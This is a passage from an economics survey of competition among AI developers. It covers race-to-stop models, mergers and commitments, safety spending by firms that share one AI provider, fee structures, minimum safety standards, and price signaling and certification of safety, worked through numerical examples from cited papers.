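Both firms develop at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. The danger comes from the leading firm's development. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends but their profits continue. A firm compares the proportional gain in profit from a little more development with the rate at which disaster might end all its profits. If both firms are still active when the gain no longer exceeds that rate, one can safely stop, because the other will see it stop and do the same. Neither firm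 develops past that point in any equilibrium.

An invented example shows how the number of firms affects this ceiling. Suppose n equally advanced firms share a fixed prize, and further development raises a firm's share at a rate of 20 × (1 − 1/n) percent a year. The yearly disaster rate starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points with each year of development.

| Number of firms | Latest stopping time | Chance of disaster by then |
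|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 22% |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 36% |
| 5 | 8 years | 47% |

Fudenberg and Koh analyze two firms, but they note that the argument for a ceiling on how long the race can last extends to more. Firms may stop before that ceiling. With two firms, the earliest they would stop is when one would stop if its rival had never started, about 3.4 years in the example. With more competitors, the race can still be longer and more dangerous, but the ceiling prevents it from going on forever.

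If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they again race endlessly, because the firm that stops first loses ground for too long before the other follows. With faster detection, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so development can go past the ceiling.

The outcome also depends on how much firms trust each other. If a firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, every equilibrium is an endless race when trust is low, and both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible when trust is intermediate. Faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop, but it helps once detection is fast enough for each firm to expect a quick response.

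The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can also slow down without stopping for good. "Pacing" means keeping capability level with the safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent, and that the threshold advances at 40 percent of full speed. Each year at full speed then adds 0.6 years' worth of full-speed progress beyond what pacing would. If both firms switch from pacing to full speed, their profits grow faster by 0.6 × (50 − 30) = 12 percentage points. If one firm switches and its rival's behaviour does not change, its own profit grows faster by 0.6 × 50 = 30 points.

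If the disaster rate above the threshold is constant, these two figures are the cut-offs:

- Below 12 percent a year, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by pacing.
- Between 12 and 30 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, though both firms prefer pacing.
- Above 30 percent, pacing remains an equilibrium and constant racing does not.

A larger danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the leading firm determines the danger. It can make both firms safer by slowing down, and it still earns profits. A larger danger does not encourage restraint in Tan's model, because if one player does not deploy, its rival will. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep racing if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety research takes too long.

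Secrecy also weakens restraint. Suppose each firm paces because it expects its rival to race after discovering a violation, but a new system stays hidden until its release. With the numbers above, a disaster rate of 20 percent and future profits discounted at 25 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing if discovery takes no more than 2.9 years. At a disaster rate of 15 percent, the limit is about one year.

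### Mergers, commitments and a cautious public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In the example of prizes and catastrophes, merging five firms into two lowers the risk from 16.7 to 11.1 percent when resources are abundant. A subsidy that adds resources raises the risk with five firms but lowers it with two. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power could raise the risk in a market that already has few firms.

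The case for mergers is based on only some of their effects. Dziuda acknowledges that competition can benefit consumers. Two firms that merge might also stop checking each other's work or trying different approaches to safety, and none of these models includes those effects.

A firm may be able to reduce the danger without a merger if it can commit to a slower pace. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to putting 5 percent of its resources into speed instead of 11.1 percent. Its rival's best response is to slow to 8.0 percent, because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous. The risk falls to 6.8 percent, and the committed firm's expected payoff rises from 1.1 to 1.6. Its rival's payoff rises more, from 1.1 to 3.6, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment.

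Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment can make rivals slow down, but Gan shows that rivals do not always do so. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps if it does not win. With two laboratories, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times as large, and with five, more than 15 times. One laboratory's commitment is therefore less likely to slow the others when there are more laboratories.

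In Gan's model of three laboratories, even a drastic commitment by one of them reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one laboratory cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three.

Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow development. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. If audits led every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories would also raise the share they use for research to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared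 with 4 percent if a common rule also limited research.

A government can instead enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome, partly by making private firms more cautious. In the invented example, suppose such a project has the same resources as each firm and puts 5 percent of them into speed. If it replaces one of three firms, the risk falls from 14.3 to 10.8 percent. If it joins two existing firms, the risk falls only from 11.1 to 10.8 percent, because the firms respond to the extra competitor by raising their speed shares to 12.0 percent.

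The firms put less into speed if they benefit from the project's success. If a safe public win is worth 5 to each of them, perhaps because the government licenses the system to everyone, they reduce their speed shares to 10.3 percent and the risk falls to 9.3 percent. A public competitor thus reduces risk more if the firms lose less when it wins.

Sharing research can remove the effect of the number of laboratories. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. The hurdle would be r for any number of laboratories, the same as under a common rule. However, Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

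## Do firms sharing one AI provider spend too much or too little on safety?

When several companies build products on one provider's AI model, the provider's safety training helps all of them, while each company's own safety training helps only that company. In Tsoy's model of such a market, which covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, the companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and the provider may spend too little by the same measure.

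### From the provider's data to the customer's price

The provider moves first and decides how much data to collect for safety training. Its data are general, so they help with a particular task less than data that a downstream firm collects for itself. Tsoy represents this by raising the provider's amount to a power ρ between 0 and 1:

safety data behind a product = firm's own data + (provider's data)^ρ.

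With ρ = 0.5, 100 units from the provider are worth as much to each firm as 10 units of its own. (One of the provider's units stands for the model's safety before any extra training. The Greek letters again have new meanings.)

The provider then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Tsoy uses "Nash-in-Nash" bargaining, in which each pair splits the gain from its deal in a fixed proportion, taking all other deals as given. If access to the model is worth 10 to a firm and the provider's bargaining power is 0.5, the provider gets 5.

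Next, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add. This determines its unit cost:

unit cost = a + b/(safety data)^β.

The constant a contains production costs and the accident costs that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the accident cost that training can remove. With β = 1, it halves whenever the data double. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use, so every unit sold carries an expected accident cost. Extra training does not make the product less useful, because a already reflects the best balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only bring the firm closer to that balance.

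Finally, the firms decide how much to produce. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given, and prices adjust until customers buy everything. For each consumer,

firm's price = 1 − its own output − γ × its rivals' total output.

The parameter γ measures how similar the products are. They hardly compete when γ is near 0 and are almost interchangeable when it is near 1. Customers do not pay extra for safety, so safety affects them only through prices.

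### How safety spending takes sales from rivals

With two firms, γ = 0.5 and equal costs, the equilibrium price is

0.4 + 0.6 × unit cost.

If safety training lowers both firms' unit cost by 0.10, the price falls by 0.06 and the firms keep the other 0.04 as a higher margin. With five firms, the price would fall by 0.075.

Suppose there are 1,000 consumers and training would reduce a firm's unit cost from 0.50 to 0.40. The profits in the table do not deduct the cost of training.

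| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm trains: each firm | 0.70 | 200 | 40.0 |
| Both train: each firm | 0.64 | 240 | 57.6 |
| One trains: that firm | 0.65 | 253 | 64.2 |
| One trains: its rival | 0.69 | 187 | 34.8 |

A firm that trains alone raises its profit by 24.2 before the cost of training. It saves money on every unit and can produce more, which leads its rival to produce less. If the rival has already trained, training still raises the firm's profit by 22.8. If training costs 20, each firm does better by paying for it whatever the other does, but when both pay, each earns 37.6 instead of the 40 it would earn if neither trained. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms spend more on safety than is good for their profits.

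The firms' customers are better off because they pay less and buy more. Their benefit, the value of what they buy minus what they pay, rises by 26.4, from 60 to 86.4. This gain exceeds the two firms' combined loss of 4.8, so the spending raises welfare.

The same logic appears in older work on research spending. Brander and Spencer (1983), in *Strategic Commitment with R&D*, showed that two firms that do research before they produce spend more on it for strategic reasons, which increases output, lowers industry profit, and may raise welfare.

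### Why more competitors can mean overspending and less safety

How much data should a firm want behind its product? Let A be the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by 1, and let λ be the cost of a unit of its own data. The firm then minimises

A × b/(safety data)^β + λ × own data.

This gives a target of

(β × b × A/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

If the provider's data already reach the target, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference. For example, if A × b is 900, λ is 1 and β is 1, the target is √900 = 30. If the provider's data are worth 10 to the firm, it collects another 20.

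A firm has a higher target if it sells more or if accidents cost it more. Doubling either A or b raises the target by 41 percent when β is 1.

The value of A depends on competition. Suppose one firm cuts its unit cost slightly, saving it 1 on the units it already sells. The table shows who gains and loses when γ is 0.5, and what this implies for the firms' targets when β is 1.

| | 2 firms | 5 firms | 8 firms |
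|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Loss to its rivals | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Gain to consumers | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| **Rise in industry profit** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| **Rise in welfare** | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Firm's target relative to the industry-profit target | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.83 |
| Firm's target relative to the welfare target | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Firm's target (two firms = 100) | 100 | 83 | 72 |

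Both benchmarks let the firms coordinate their safety spending but leave them competing on output.

With five firms, each firm counts its own gain of 1.17 but not its rivals' loss of 0.67, so the industry gains only 0.50. Since the target grows with the square root of the gain, each firm's target is √(1.17/0.50), or about 1.5, times the level that maximises industry profit. The ratio can be larger for the firms' own spending, because the provider's data count towards the target. If those data already cover 10 of the 30 units in the earlier example, each firm adds 20, but industry profit would be highest if each added just under 10.

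Yet going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent. Each firm sells 37.5 percent less, so a given cut in unit cost saves it less money. Each also has more sales to take from rivals, but this only partly offsets the smaller saving. The target that would maximise industry profit falls further, by 37.5 percent. Adding competitors therefore widens the gap between what firms spend and what would maximise their joint profit, even though each firm spends less.

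If the firms do all the safety training themselves, five firms together spend about twice as much as two, but each product is less safe and the removable accident cost per unit is 21 percent higher. Someone who looked only at total industry spending would conclude that safety was better with five firms, even though each firm's customers would see more accidents.

Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, found the same pattern in a wide range of markets, with each firm tending to spend less on cost reduction when there are more firms. He also found that firms spend more when their products are closer substitutes, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink. In Tsoy's model, average demand does shrink, because customers who already own one product have less use for a similar one. With five firms, each firm's target therefore falls as γ rises to about 0.82, and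 recovers by only about 1 percent as γ approaches 1.

These figures depend on how fast safety training reduces accidents. If β is 0.34, the exponent Jagadeesan and colleagues use for language models, five firms aim for 1.9 times the industry-profit level instead of 1.5 times. The fall when going from two firms to five is then 25 percent instead of 17 percent.

### When firms exceed the welfare benchmark

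A firm's target is above even the welfare target if its rivals' losses are larger than consumers' gains. With m firms, this happens when

γ² × (m − 1) + γ > 2.

Two firms can never meet this condition, because γ is below 1. Three meet it if γ is above 0.78, five if γ is above 0.59 and ten if γ is above 0.42. In the table, where γ is 0.5, it takes at least eight firms, and with eight each firm's target is only about 1 percent too high. *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura, 1993) likewise finds that firms competing on output can have an incentive to spend more on cost reduction than is good for society.

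When β is 1, the target stays below √2 times the welfare target, however large m and γ become. Its ratio to the industry-profit target has no upper limit. Strong competition can therefore lead firms to spend several times what would maximize their joint profit, but at most about 41 percent more than is best for welfare.

This welfare benchmark omits harm to consumers for which firms do not pay. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, where it has two opposing effects on the best level of safety spending. If training can prevent the harm, the best level rises. With eight firms, uncompensated harm equal to a little over 3 percent of the firms' own removable accident costs is enough to cancel the overspending. If the uncompensated harm is as large as those costs, firms do not overspend at any values of m and γ. But some harm may remain however much the firms train. A safer product is cheaper and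 sells more, which increases this remaining harm and lowers the best level of spending.

The overspending also depends on rivals learning nothing from a firm's safety work. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* that competing firms spend more on research than cooperating ones if few of the benefits reach rivals, but less if many do. Downstream firms might therefore underspend if they published their safety data or used the same contractor to collect them.

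### Why the provider may underinvest

The provider pays no accident costs in the main model. It invests in safety because a safer AI system is worth more to its customers, who then pay higher fees, but it receives only part of what they gain.

Suppose the five firms with a target of 30 pay fixed subscription fees, ρ and the provider's bargaining power are both 0.5, and a unit of data costs the provider 1/8. The provider collects 100 units, worth 10 to each firm, and each firm adds 20 of its own. Industry profit and welfare would both be higher if the provider collected 400 units, worth 20 to each firm, and each firm added 10. The extra 300 units would cost the provider 37.5 and save the firms a total of 50. The provider would receive only half of that saving, or 25, in higher fees, so it does not collect the extra units.

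The firms would pay for the extra data if they could all sign a contract in advance, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has paid for its training. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a company invests too little because it expects to share the return with someone who did not share the cost. Tsoy describes it as a collective-action problem and suggests that a subsidy to the provider, partly financed by taxes on the firms, might help.

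In this example the shortfall wastes money, because five firms separately collect data that the provider could have collected once. It doesn't make the products less safe, because each firm reaches its target of 30 either way. As long as the firms add data of their own, a better model is worth to them only what it saves on that data, so the provider's choice does not depend on how costly accidents are.

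### When the provider replaces its customers' spending

Each new customer pays the provider a fee, so the provider's return on safety rises as it gains customers, while each customer's own safety target falls. With enough customers, the provider supplies so much safety that they stop adding any of their own. With the same settings and γ = 0.5, this happens when there are twelve or more firms.

| Number of firms | Provider's data | What those data are worth to each firm | Data each firm adds | Safety data behind each product |
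|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 4.2 | 24.2 |
| 20 | 572 | 23.9 | 0 | 23.9 |
| 50 | 614 | 24.8 | 0 | 24.8 |

At first, additional competitors make products less safe, because each firm aims for a lower level of safety and the provider's extra data only replace data that the firms would have collected. Once the firms stop collecting data, safety depends only on the provider, and further customers raise it slightly.

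The provider may then spend more on safety than would maximize industry profit, but less than would maximize welfare. With twenty firms, industry profit would be highest if the provider's data were worth 18.5 to each firm, and welfare would be highest at 28.6. The actual figure is 23.9. The provider receives only half of each firm's gain from a safer model, which reduces its spending. But that gain includes sales the firm would otherwise lose to rivals, so the provider has a reason to spend more, because it profits from competition that lowers total industry profit.

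### Fees per token and subscriptions

AI providers often charge by the token, a small unit of text that a language model processes. Tsoy compares this with a subscription, under which a firm pays a fixed fee plus the actual running cost of each token.

A per-token fee above running cost raises the firm's unit cost. With five firms and γ = 0.5, a fee that adds 0.04 to every firm's unit cost raises prices by 0.03. A subscription does not change prices, because the firm pays the same amount however much it sells.

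A per-token fee also reduces the provider's share of a firm's gain, from 50 to about 43 percent. If only one firm's fee goes up, that firm loses sales to its rivals, so paying the provider an extra 1 costs the firm 1.17. In the five-firm example, the provider then collects about 73 units of safety data instead of 100, and the firms make up the difference. With twenty firms, the firms add no data themselves, so the data behind each product fall from 23.9 to 22.1 and the products are less safe.

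Subscriptions therefore lead to more investment by the provider and lower prices, but they can leave the downstream firms worse off. When a firm bargains, it compares having the AI model with being the only firm that lacks it. In the five-firm example, which leaves out accident and training costs, a small saving from the model is worth 1.17 to a firm on that comparison. But when all five firms have the model, each gains only 0.50 compared with none having it. If the provider takes half of the 1.17, about 0.58, each firm pays more than it gains. All five would be better off if none had the model, but no firm would give it up alone. With per-token fees, the firms pass much of the cost on to customers and still gain from the model.

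Nash-in-Nash bargaining also has a stronger theoretical basis for subscriptions than for per-token fees. *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) derives this division of gains from a game in which companies take turns making offers. The proof covers fixed payments that do not affect how the companies compete afterwards, which excludes per-token fees. The usual justification for applying Nash-in-Nash to such fees assumes that a company sends a separate negotiator to each meeting and that the negotiators do not coordinate. That is hard to believe of a provider that sets one price list for all its customers.

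### Rival providers and open-weight models

In an appendix, Tsoy considers several competing providers. A firm that rejects one provider's offer can turn to another instead of doing without AI, which strengthens its bargaining position and lowers fees. The model has to include a switching cost, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until none could recover its investment.

Tsoy concludes that safety investment would stay the same and only fees would change. This holds only if each provider has as many customers as before, because the return on a provider's investment depends on how many firms it serves. If two providers served ten of the twenty firms each, the safety data behind each product would fall from 23.9 to about 19.0. The two providers would also each pay for much the same training.

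Even a potential competitor limits the fees a provider can charge. Suppose an entrant offers to do as much safety training as the existing provider but must recover the full cost from a single firm. The existing provider's only advantage is that it can spread that cost over all its customers. With subscriptions and equal bargaining power, the existing provider makes a profit only if it has more than two customers.

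A free open-weight model has the same effect on fees if firms use it only as a bargaining threat. If they adopt it, no provider has an incentive to pay for additional safety training, and each firm must reach its target alone. In the twenty-firm example, the amount of data behind each product would fall from 23.9 to 18.5. With five firms, the amount would stay at 30, but each firm would have to pay for almost all of the data behind its product.

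### Making the provider liable

In another appendix, the provider pays for accidents at its customers' firms. If it only takes over part of what those firms already pay, it raises its fees by the same amount, and safety spending and everyone's profits don't change. A liable provider wants its customers to be careful, so this result assumes that it can bargain with each firm over the firm's safety training as well as the fee.

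Additional liability makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes the product more expensive, so firms sell less and have less reason to spend on training. Suppose unit cost is 0.5 below the highest price any customer would pay. If the new liability doubles the accident cost that training can remove and changes nothing else, the firms' target rises by 41 percent. If it instead raises that removable cost by only 10 percent and adds 0.1 to unit cost regardless of how much anyone trains, the target falls by 6 percent. Liability for accidents that nobody knows how to prevent can therefore reduce spending on those that training could prevent.

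### When firms differ or leave the market

The main results assume that the downstream firms have the same costs. If the firms differ, each has its own target, which is higher for firms that sell more or suffer more from accidents. The provider's data may be enough for a small travel agency but not for a large one, which keeps collecting its own. Tsoy finds that the provider's investment behaves similarly but has no simple formula.

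The formulas also require cost changes to be small. The removable accident cost and the saving from using AI, added together, must be far below

(2 − γ)/(2 + γ × (m − 2)) × (highest price − unit cost).

If the gap between the highest price and unit cost is 0.5 and γ is 0.5, this limit is about 0.38 for two firms, 0.21 for five and 0.03 for fifty. With more firms, a given cost advantage can take more sales from each rival, so one of them has to close sooner. The fifty-firm row in the table of provider data is therefore valid only if the AI model changes costs very little. That is true of few of the industries where people expect AI to matter most.

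Tsoy sketches what might happen with larger changes. If a firm would have to close without AI, its spending rule stays the same, but the bargain over fees changes, which changes the provider's investment. If AI drives some firms out, the same analysis applies to those that remain. A fall from five firms to two would raise each remaining firm's target by about 21 percent. The outcome is harder to predict if a firm can eliminate a rival by spending more than a certain amount on safety. Firms may then follow the usual rule or spend just enough to reach that threshold, while a firm that leaves the market spends nothing.

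## What does safety do to prices and entry when customers value it?

In Tsoy's model, customers do not pay extra for a safer product. If customers can see how safe each system is and care about it, a developer can charge more for a safer one. The difference in safety between two developers' systems then also determines how hard they compete on price.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, built a standard model of this kind of competition. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, and finally set a price, because price is the easiest of the three to change. All customers agree on which product is better, but some will pay more for the difference than others. Economists call this vertical differentiation.

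In the examples below, quality means safety that protects the buyer. They leave out externalities, such as the harm to people shown without their consent in AI-made intimate images (an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

### How the safety gap sets prices

An incumbent sells a system with safety 1, and an entrant offers one with safety s < 1. Customers' taste for safety, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A customer who buys gets x × safety − price, and one who buys nothing gets zero. Safety and production are free. *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2004) uses this version, while in Shaked and Sutton's version customers differ in income.

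Let P be the incumbent's price and p the entrant's. A customer is indifferent between the two systems if x − P = xs − p, which means that x = (P − p)/(1 − s). Customers with a stronger taste for safety buy from the incumbent. Those between this point and p/s buy from the entrant, and the rest buy nothing. The profits are therefore

incumbent: P × [1 − (P − p)/(1 − s)]

entrant: p × [(P − p)/(1 − s) − p/s].

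Each firm's best price depends on the other's:

P = (1 − s + p)/2

p = sP/2.

Solving the two equations together gives

P = 2(1 − s)/(4 − s)

p = s(1 − s)/(4 − s).

Both prices contain the safety gap, 1 − s, and fall to zero as it closes.

| Entrant's safety | Incumbent's price | Entrant's price | Customers who buy | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.500 | – | 50% | 0.250 | – |
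| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 86% | 0.163 | 0.020 |
| 0.57 | 0.250 | 0.071 | 88% | 0.146 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 94% | 0.078 | 0.016 |

The entrant earns the most at a safety of 4/7, or about 0.57. It could offer a safer system at no cost, but the incumbent would then cut its price to keep its customers. If entry costs 0.018, a developer with safety 0.5 enters and one with safety 0.8 stays out. In the second case, the incumbent keeps its monopoly and charges 0.5.

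Price competition also limits the number of firms. A third developer half as safe as an entrant at 0.57 would earn only about 0.001. In Shaked and Sutton's version, exactly two firms enter if the highest income is between two and four times the lowest, however small the entry cost. The best two products become so cheap that even the poorest customer would rather buy one of them than take a worse one for free. If a third firm entered, all three would offer the highest quality and their prices would fall to zero. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) find such a limit in a large class of markets.

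### Minimum standards can lower prices or prevent entry

Now a regulator sets a minimum safety standard. Without it, the entrant would choose 0.57, so if the standard is higher and the entrant still enters, it offers exactly the minimum. The table keeps the entry cost at 0.018 and deducts it from welfare when the entrant pays it.

| Minimum safety | Incumbent's price | Entrant's price | Customers' benefit | Welfare |
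|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.292 | 0.440 |
| 0.7 | 0.182 | 0.064 | 0.344 | 0.456 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | No entry | 0.125 | 0.375 |

A minimum safety level of 0.7 makes the entrant's system safer and both systems cheaper. With a minimum of 0.8, the incumbent's price would fall to 0.125 if the entrant came in, but the entrant stays out and the incumbent charges 0.5, twice its price without a minimum. The only system on the market is then as safe as possible, and half of the customers buy nothing.

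Boccard and Wauthy calculate the strictest standard that still allows entry. It is about 0.74 here, but would be 0.89 if the entry cost were 0.010. A regulator therefore has to know the entry cost to tell whether a standard of 0.8 will lower prices or raise them.

They suggest limiting the incumbent's sales instead. If the incumbent may serve at most 71 percent of customers, the entrant offers full safety, because the incumbent can no longer take the whole market in a price war. Welfare is then 0.479, compared with 0.461 under the best standard. The cap is higher than the 58 percent of customers the incumbent would serve without any rule.

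The incumbent in this example cannot improve its own system. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) lets both firms choose their quality, with a higher fixed cost for a better product. When a standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve its product, the other firm improves its own to restore some of the quality gap. The gap still narrows, so prices fall relative to quality. More customers buy, and all of them are better off than without the standard. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when better products also benefit other people, as safety products do.

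The same numbers illustrate Ronnen's argument if both firms are already selling when a standard of 0.8 takes effect. If the safer firm raises its safety from 1 to 1.1, its profit rises from 0.078 to 0.112, before the cost of the improvement, and its rival's rises from 0.016 to 0.020. Prices become 0.183 and 0.067, still lower than without the standard. But if the rival has not yet entered, the safer firm does best to stay at 1, because improving to 1.1 would make entry profitable for the rival and end a monopoly that earns a profit of 0.25.

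### When standards reduce welfare

Firms compete on price in Ronnen's model but on output in Tsoy's. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that even a mild standard reduces welfare when firms compete on output. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that such firms compete less fiercely even when their products are similar, so narrowing the quality gap does less to restrain prices. Customers as a group still gain, but by less than the firms lose.

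The effect on entry also changes when developers compete on output. If safety is free and customers' tastes are spread from 0 to 1, the entrant's profit is s/(4 − s)², which rises from 0.041 at a safety of 0.5 to 0.078 at 0.8. The standard that kept the entrant out under price competition would therefore not do so here unless the extra safety were expensive.

Earlier work had shown that a standard can help firms that compete on price collude to keep prices high. Napel and Oldehaver find that a standard can make collusion harder when firms compete on output, and the benefit may outweigh the direct loss.

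### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

Safety research and training are largely sunk costs, which a developer cannot recover if it leaves the market. If every firm must sink the same amount σ, market size determines how many firms there are. With N identical firms competing on output, each earns S/N² before the sunk cost, where S is customers' total spending. Firms enter until this equals σ, so

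N = √(S/σ).

A market four times as large therefore holds twice as many firms.

Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, argues that a larger market may not support more firms when buyers reward quality and firms decide how much to spend on it. A developer pays for an improvement once, however many customers it has, so improvements become more profitable as the market grows. Each firm raises its spending to keep up with the others, which uses up the revenue that would have supported new firms. Sutton calls such costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines them.

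In a numerical example from Ford and Stern's *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (2011), entry costs 101 at the basic quality of 1, and reaching quality u costs a further 150 × (u² − 1). Customers buy whatever offers the most quality for its price. The table applies the paper's formulas, which allow a fractional number of firms.

| Market size | Firms if quality stays at 1 | Firms if they choose quality | Quality chosen | Price | Sunk cost per firm |
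|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1 | 1.47 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.60 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.62 | 14,500 |

An entrant has to spend over 140 times as much in the largest market as in the smallest. Customers still gain from the growth, because quality rises almost tenfold while the price rises about 10 percent. Ford and Stern conclude that this kind of concentration can be good for consumers.

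Whether safety works this way depends on how developers pay for it. *Product Quality and Market Size* contrasts fixed costs with costs that rise with each unit sold. When costs rise with sales, better products must cost more, so a large market can hold many firms with different qualities and prices. Training a model to be safe is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of having people check its answers grows with the number of answers.

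So far, AI has not followed Sutton's pattern. The OECD reports that the number of model developers has risen and prices have fallen despite high entry costs. This does not refute Sutton's model, which describes a market where firms recover what they spend. Developers that investors are still funding don't have to recover their spending yet.

### When customers cannot see safety

The results so far depend on customers knowing which system is safer. Suppose instead that customers would pay 10 for a safe system and 4 for an unsafe one but cannot tell them apart. A safe system costs 7 per customer to supply and an unsafe one costs 2. If 40 percent of systems are safe, customers will pay at most 6.4 for any system, so safe firms lose money and leave. The price then falls to 4. Safe firms can stay only if at least half of the systems are safe, even though a safe system creates more value after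 subtracting costs (3 instead of 2). Macedoni (2021) studies this process in international trade and finds that minimum standards and paid certification can both improve welfare.

Reputation can keep safe firms in the market if customers eventually discover which systems are unsafe. A firm that secretly cuts safety saves 5 per customer each year until customers find out and leave for good. If next year's profit counts 0.9 times as much as this year's, staying safe is worthwhile only at a price of at least

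7 + 5 × (1 − 0.9^T)/0.9^T,

where T is the number of years before customers find out. This is 7.56 for one year and 9.62 for four. For five years it is 10.47, more than anyone will pay, so reputation no longer protects safety.

A price of 7.2 would cover the cost of a safe system, but a firm charging it would earn more by cheating. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that competition for market share can push prices this low and remove the incentive to make good products. Kranton suggests that industry associations may prevent this by limiting entry or punishing members that cut quality. New competitors therefore lower prices when customers can see how safe a system is, but may remove the reward for safety when customers cannot.

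The premium also attracts entrants. At a price of 7.56, a trusted firm's future profit is worth about 5.6 per customer. Rasmusen (1989) discusses a model in which firms spend such profits in advance to win customers' trust, and the number of firms depends on how much customers expect them to spend.

### Prices as a signal of safety

A safe firm without a reputation may be able to signal its safety through its price. In *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995), a single firm does research that customers cannot observe, so they judge its product by the price. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) adds the option of paying to disclose safety directly. In both papers, whether a high price signals a safe or an unsafe product depends on which costs the firm more per unit once liability is included.

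For example, suppose a firm charging price p sells 10 − p units if customers think its product is safe and 6 − p if they think it is unsafe. A safe unit costs 4 to make and an unsafe one costs 2. If customers could see whether the product was safe, a safe firm would charge 7 and make a profit of 9, while an unsafe firm would charge 4 and make a profit of 4.

When customers can't observe safety, an unsafe firm could also charge 7, pass as safe and earn 15. The safe firm has to raise its price to 9.46, where an unsafe firm would gain nothing by copying it. A high price signals safety because the safe firm has higher unit costs, so it loses less profit on each lost sale. But the safe firm now sells about half a unit instead of three and earns 2.9, less than it would have earned by selling a product that customers knew was unsafe.

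With a penalty of 4 on each unsafe unit, a low price signals safety instead of a high one. An unsafe unit now costs its maker 6, so the safe firm can prove its safety by charging 6, a price at which an unsafe firm would make no profit. The safe firm earns 8 and serves far more customers than it would without the penalty. If the penalty is at least 5, it can charge its normal price of 7. Liability can make safe products cheaper when customers cannot see safety.

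Audits that reveal safety are another solution, but firms may buy too few or too many. Without the penalty, an audit raises the safe firm's profit by 6.1 and the combined gain of firm and customers by 10.4. If the audit costs 8, the firm won't buy it, even though the combined gain exceeds the cost. With the penalty of 4, the firm would pay up to 1 for an audit that let it raise its price from 6 to 7, even though customers would lose 3.5. Daughety and Reinganum (2008) find both kinds of mistake.

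### Certification of AI systems

A developer's own description of its system is weaker evidence than an audit. Pieces Technology, an AI company in Dallas, settled with the Texas attorney general after an investigation into whether its tool was as accurate as it had claimed. A ProMarket article describes the case and recommends a voluntary rating system. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify advanced AI developers. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Liability can also help to reveal safety, so limiting it would make the quality of the certificates more important.

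Shapiro and Vu (2025) study two sellers whose quality buyers cannot observe, and find that certification errors have two opposing effects on profits. One arises because errors make the sellers look more alike to buyers. In the model with visible safety, firms that look alike compete harder on price, which leaves less profit to pay for entry.

Few models of AI developers combine price competition with safety that customers value. *Markets for Models* (2025) includes entry and prices but not safety. Its customers can buy several AI models, and each seller charges the value its model adds to the others. In *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025), firms compete on price and on two kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases. Customers differ in which error they mind more, so they may disagree about which product is best.

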